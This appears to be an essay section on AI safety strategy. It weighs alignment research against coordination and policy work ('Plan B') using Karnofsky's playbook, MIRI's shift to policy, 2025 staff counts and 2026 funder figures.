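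In a footnote to MIRI's strategy update, a dissenter at the institute argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and over the next one to three years expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation. A reader went further, predicting that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

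Events since then have given both sides some support. The steps towards coordination in 2026 went further than most people expected in 2023, but they did not limit how powerful AI may become, so the dissenter's doubts about quick regulation look reasonable too. It is hard to know how much of the political change came from campaigning and how much from AI companies' accidents.

When MIRI switched from alignment research to policy work, it didn't know how many of its existing donors would fund the new work, and it had to hire and train new staff. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and had about $16 million in reserve (MIRI, 2024). An organisation that expects to switch plans when the first one fails should allow a few years to secure funding and build a new team.

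### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" to a plan. He uses "plan" to mean an approach that assumes people will fail unless they achieve several unlikely things. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing, but that this chance is far too low. He therefore looks for kinds of work that help a little if they go slightly well, help a lot if they go very well, and remain useful even if people neglect the other kinds.

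His playbook has four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. Alignment research and careful AI companies mostly support the single-developer strategy, while standards and monitoring are mostly a Plan B. He has views about which parts need more people, but thinks it is reasonable for most individuals to choose by personal fit.

His forecast is easiest to compare with what happened on standards. He imagined several leading companies adopting a loose, voluntary standard, others joining to protect their reputations, and governments later hiring the people who developed it and copying their methods. The promises of 2026, such as the White House accord, look like the beginning of this. But governments haven't made the rules binding or enforced them abroad, which was the more important half of the forecast.

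Karnofsky considers helping an AI company the trickiest and riskiest choice on his list. A careful company can pay for a lot of safety research, try out good practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience they can take into government. But until AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, its leaders can always argue that they need to move fast now to do good later. He knows of no foolproof way to tell which leaders to trust. He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

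He suggested that a careful company could avoid speeding up the race if it never released anything more advanced than what its rivals had already released. This will be hard for a company in the lead, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview shows. The largest benefit he describes requires a lead of several months, which would allow huge amounts of automated alignment research. Since leads have usually lasted weeks, someone who joins a company for these benefits today should give more weight to the smaller ones.

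### Where the people are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best recent count of staff, estimated in September 2025 that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The same writer's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

Non-technical work has therefore grown much faster, though perhaps not fivefold, since part of the apparent jump probably comes from a more thorough count. In another version of the analysis, the non-technical field grew about 30% a year, which would mean roughly 230 people worked in it in 2022.

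Using these numbers in the model requires the strong assumption that doubling the staff on either side would raise that side's chance of success by the same amount. One more person then makes a bigger difference on the smaller side. With 600 people on one side and 500 on the other, an extra person moves *q* 1.2 times as far as *p*. That is about the ratio at which Plan B breaks even if each of the six premises has an 80% chance, but well below the 1.9 needed if each has a 90% chance. With 300 and 100 people, the ratio would have been 3, and Plan B would have been the better choice in both cases.

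But some technical staff also help with a Plan B, and some non-technical staff don't work on one. About 100 of the technical staff were at METR, Apollo Research and AISI, whose tests of dangerous AI help both strategies. The European AI Office had 50 of the non-technical staff, while organisations that the count classed as advocacy had only 79 between them. The count credits Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI.

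If only half of the 500 do work that a Plan B needs, the ratio rises to 2.4, and Plan B is ahead again at both 80% and 90%. An academic researcher also warned that the count misses many people who work on AI safety outside dedicated organisations. The numbers are too rough to settle the choice, but they show that Plan B work is less neglected than it was in 2022.

### Where the money is

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The document gives no separate total for governance.

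Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, compares the main funders. Its figures are often estimates, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. These are five of the largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, governance, training and new organisations |
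| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AIs |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe, cooperation in Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Reducing extinction risk, including through limits on AI |

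The funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The bulletin doesn't divide this between technical work and governance. Subtracting Coefficient Giving's $351 million from Manifund's $409 million wouldn't give its governance spending either, because the two figures cover different sets of grants.

Technical work still seems to get most of the money, judging by the largest grants. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research. The Resolution grant alone is about as much as Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together expect to give in the year, and not all of their money goes to policy.

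Plan B work could still grow quickly. Coefficient Giving has set up a separate team for American AI policy, and its job advertisement says each new grantmaker will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its international AI policy work, has a list of projects he would like someone to start, which includes technology for verifying agreements.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Muehlhauser argues that the field mainly lacks people who can judge projects and find founders for new ones. He thinks a new grantmaker could move more than $30 million in the first year. A commenter doubted this, naming five established organisations that could each use another $10 million well right away. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want a wider range of funders, may be waiting for a review or may not meet his organisation's standard.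 Both could be right, since it is easier to give more to an existing organisation than to create a new one. Plan B needs several organisations that don't exist yet, so it probably suffers more from a shortage of founders.

Who provides the funding matters more for Plan B than for technical research. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies a Plan B would have to restrain. A group that depended on the foundation's grants might hesitate to campaign for a halt. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says it gives away, by default, its shares in the AI companies it invests in, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

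### Specialise or mix?

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about 2023, made the case for specialising in alignment. It estimated that the world had 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. It argued that alignment was solvable but had never received a serious effort, and called for projects on the scale of the moon landing. It also expected society to respond to the danger without much prompting, as Americans did in 2020 when they went from dismissing covid-19 to locking down within weeks. If *q* will rise anyway once people are frightened, specialists should spend their time on *p*.

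The comparison with covid-19 supports preparing for coordination early at least as strongly as it supports waiting. A government can impose a stay-at-home order overnight, but producing tested monitoring equipment or a list of every AI chip takes longer.

People who favour Plan B can also argue for specialising, because some projects are worth little until they are nearly complete. Suppose Plan B includes an inspection system that needs 60 skilled people, and only 100 are available for both plans. An even split would leave the system unfinished, so it would be better to give Plan B 60 people or not to build the system at all.

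Uncertainty, the usual reason for a mix, isn't enough on its own to justify one in this model. Someone who gives equal odds to *p* being 0.2 or 0.8 should value a small gain in *q* as if *p* were 0.5, and might still put everything into one plan. A mix is better when each plan's first projects do more good than its later ones, or when people expect to learn which plan is working and want to be able to expand it. The second reason applies only if both plans already have experienced staff. Coefficient Giving similarly thinks money is worth more to an organisation now than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

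A field can work on both even if each person specialises. A good machine-learning researcher would probably contribute less as a mediocre lobbyist, and a former diplomat can do more for a treaty than for interpretability. The hardest people to place are those who could do either, such as an engineer choosing between securing a company's AI and building the equipment to inspect it. For them, the number of people already doing each job is a better guide than an estimate of *p*.
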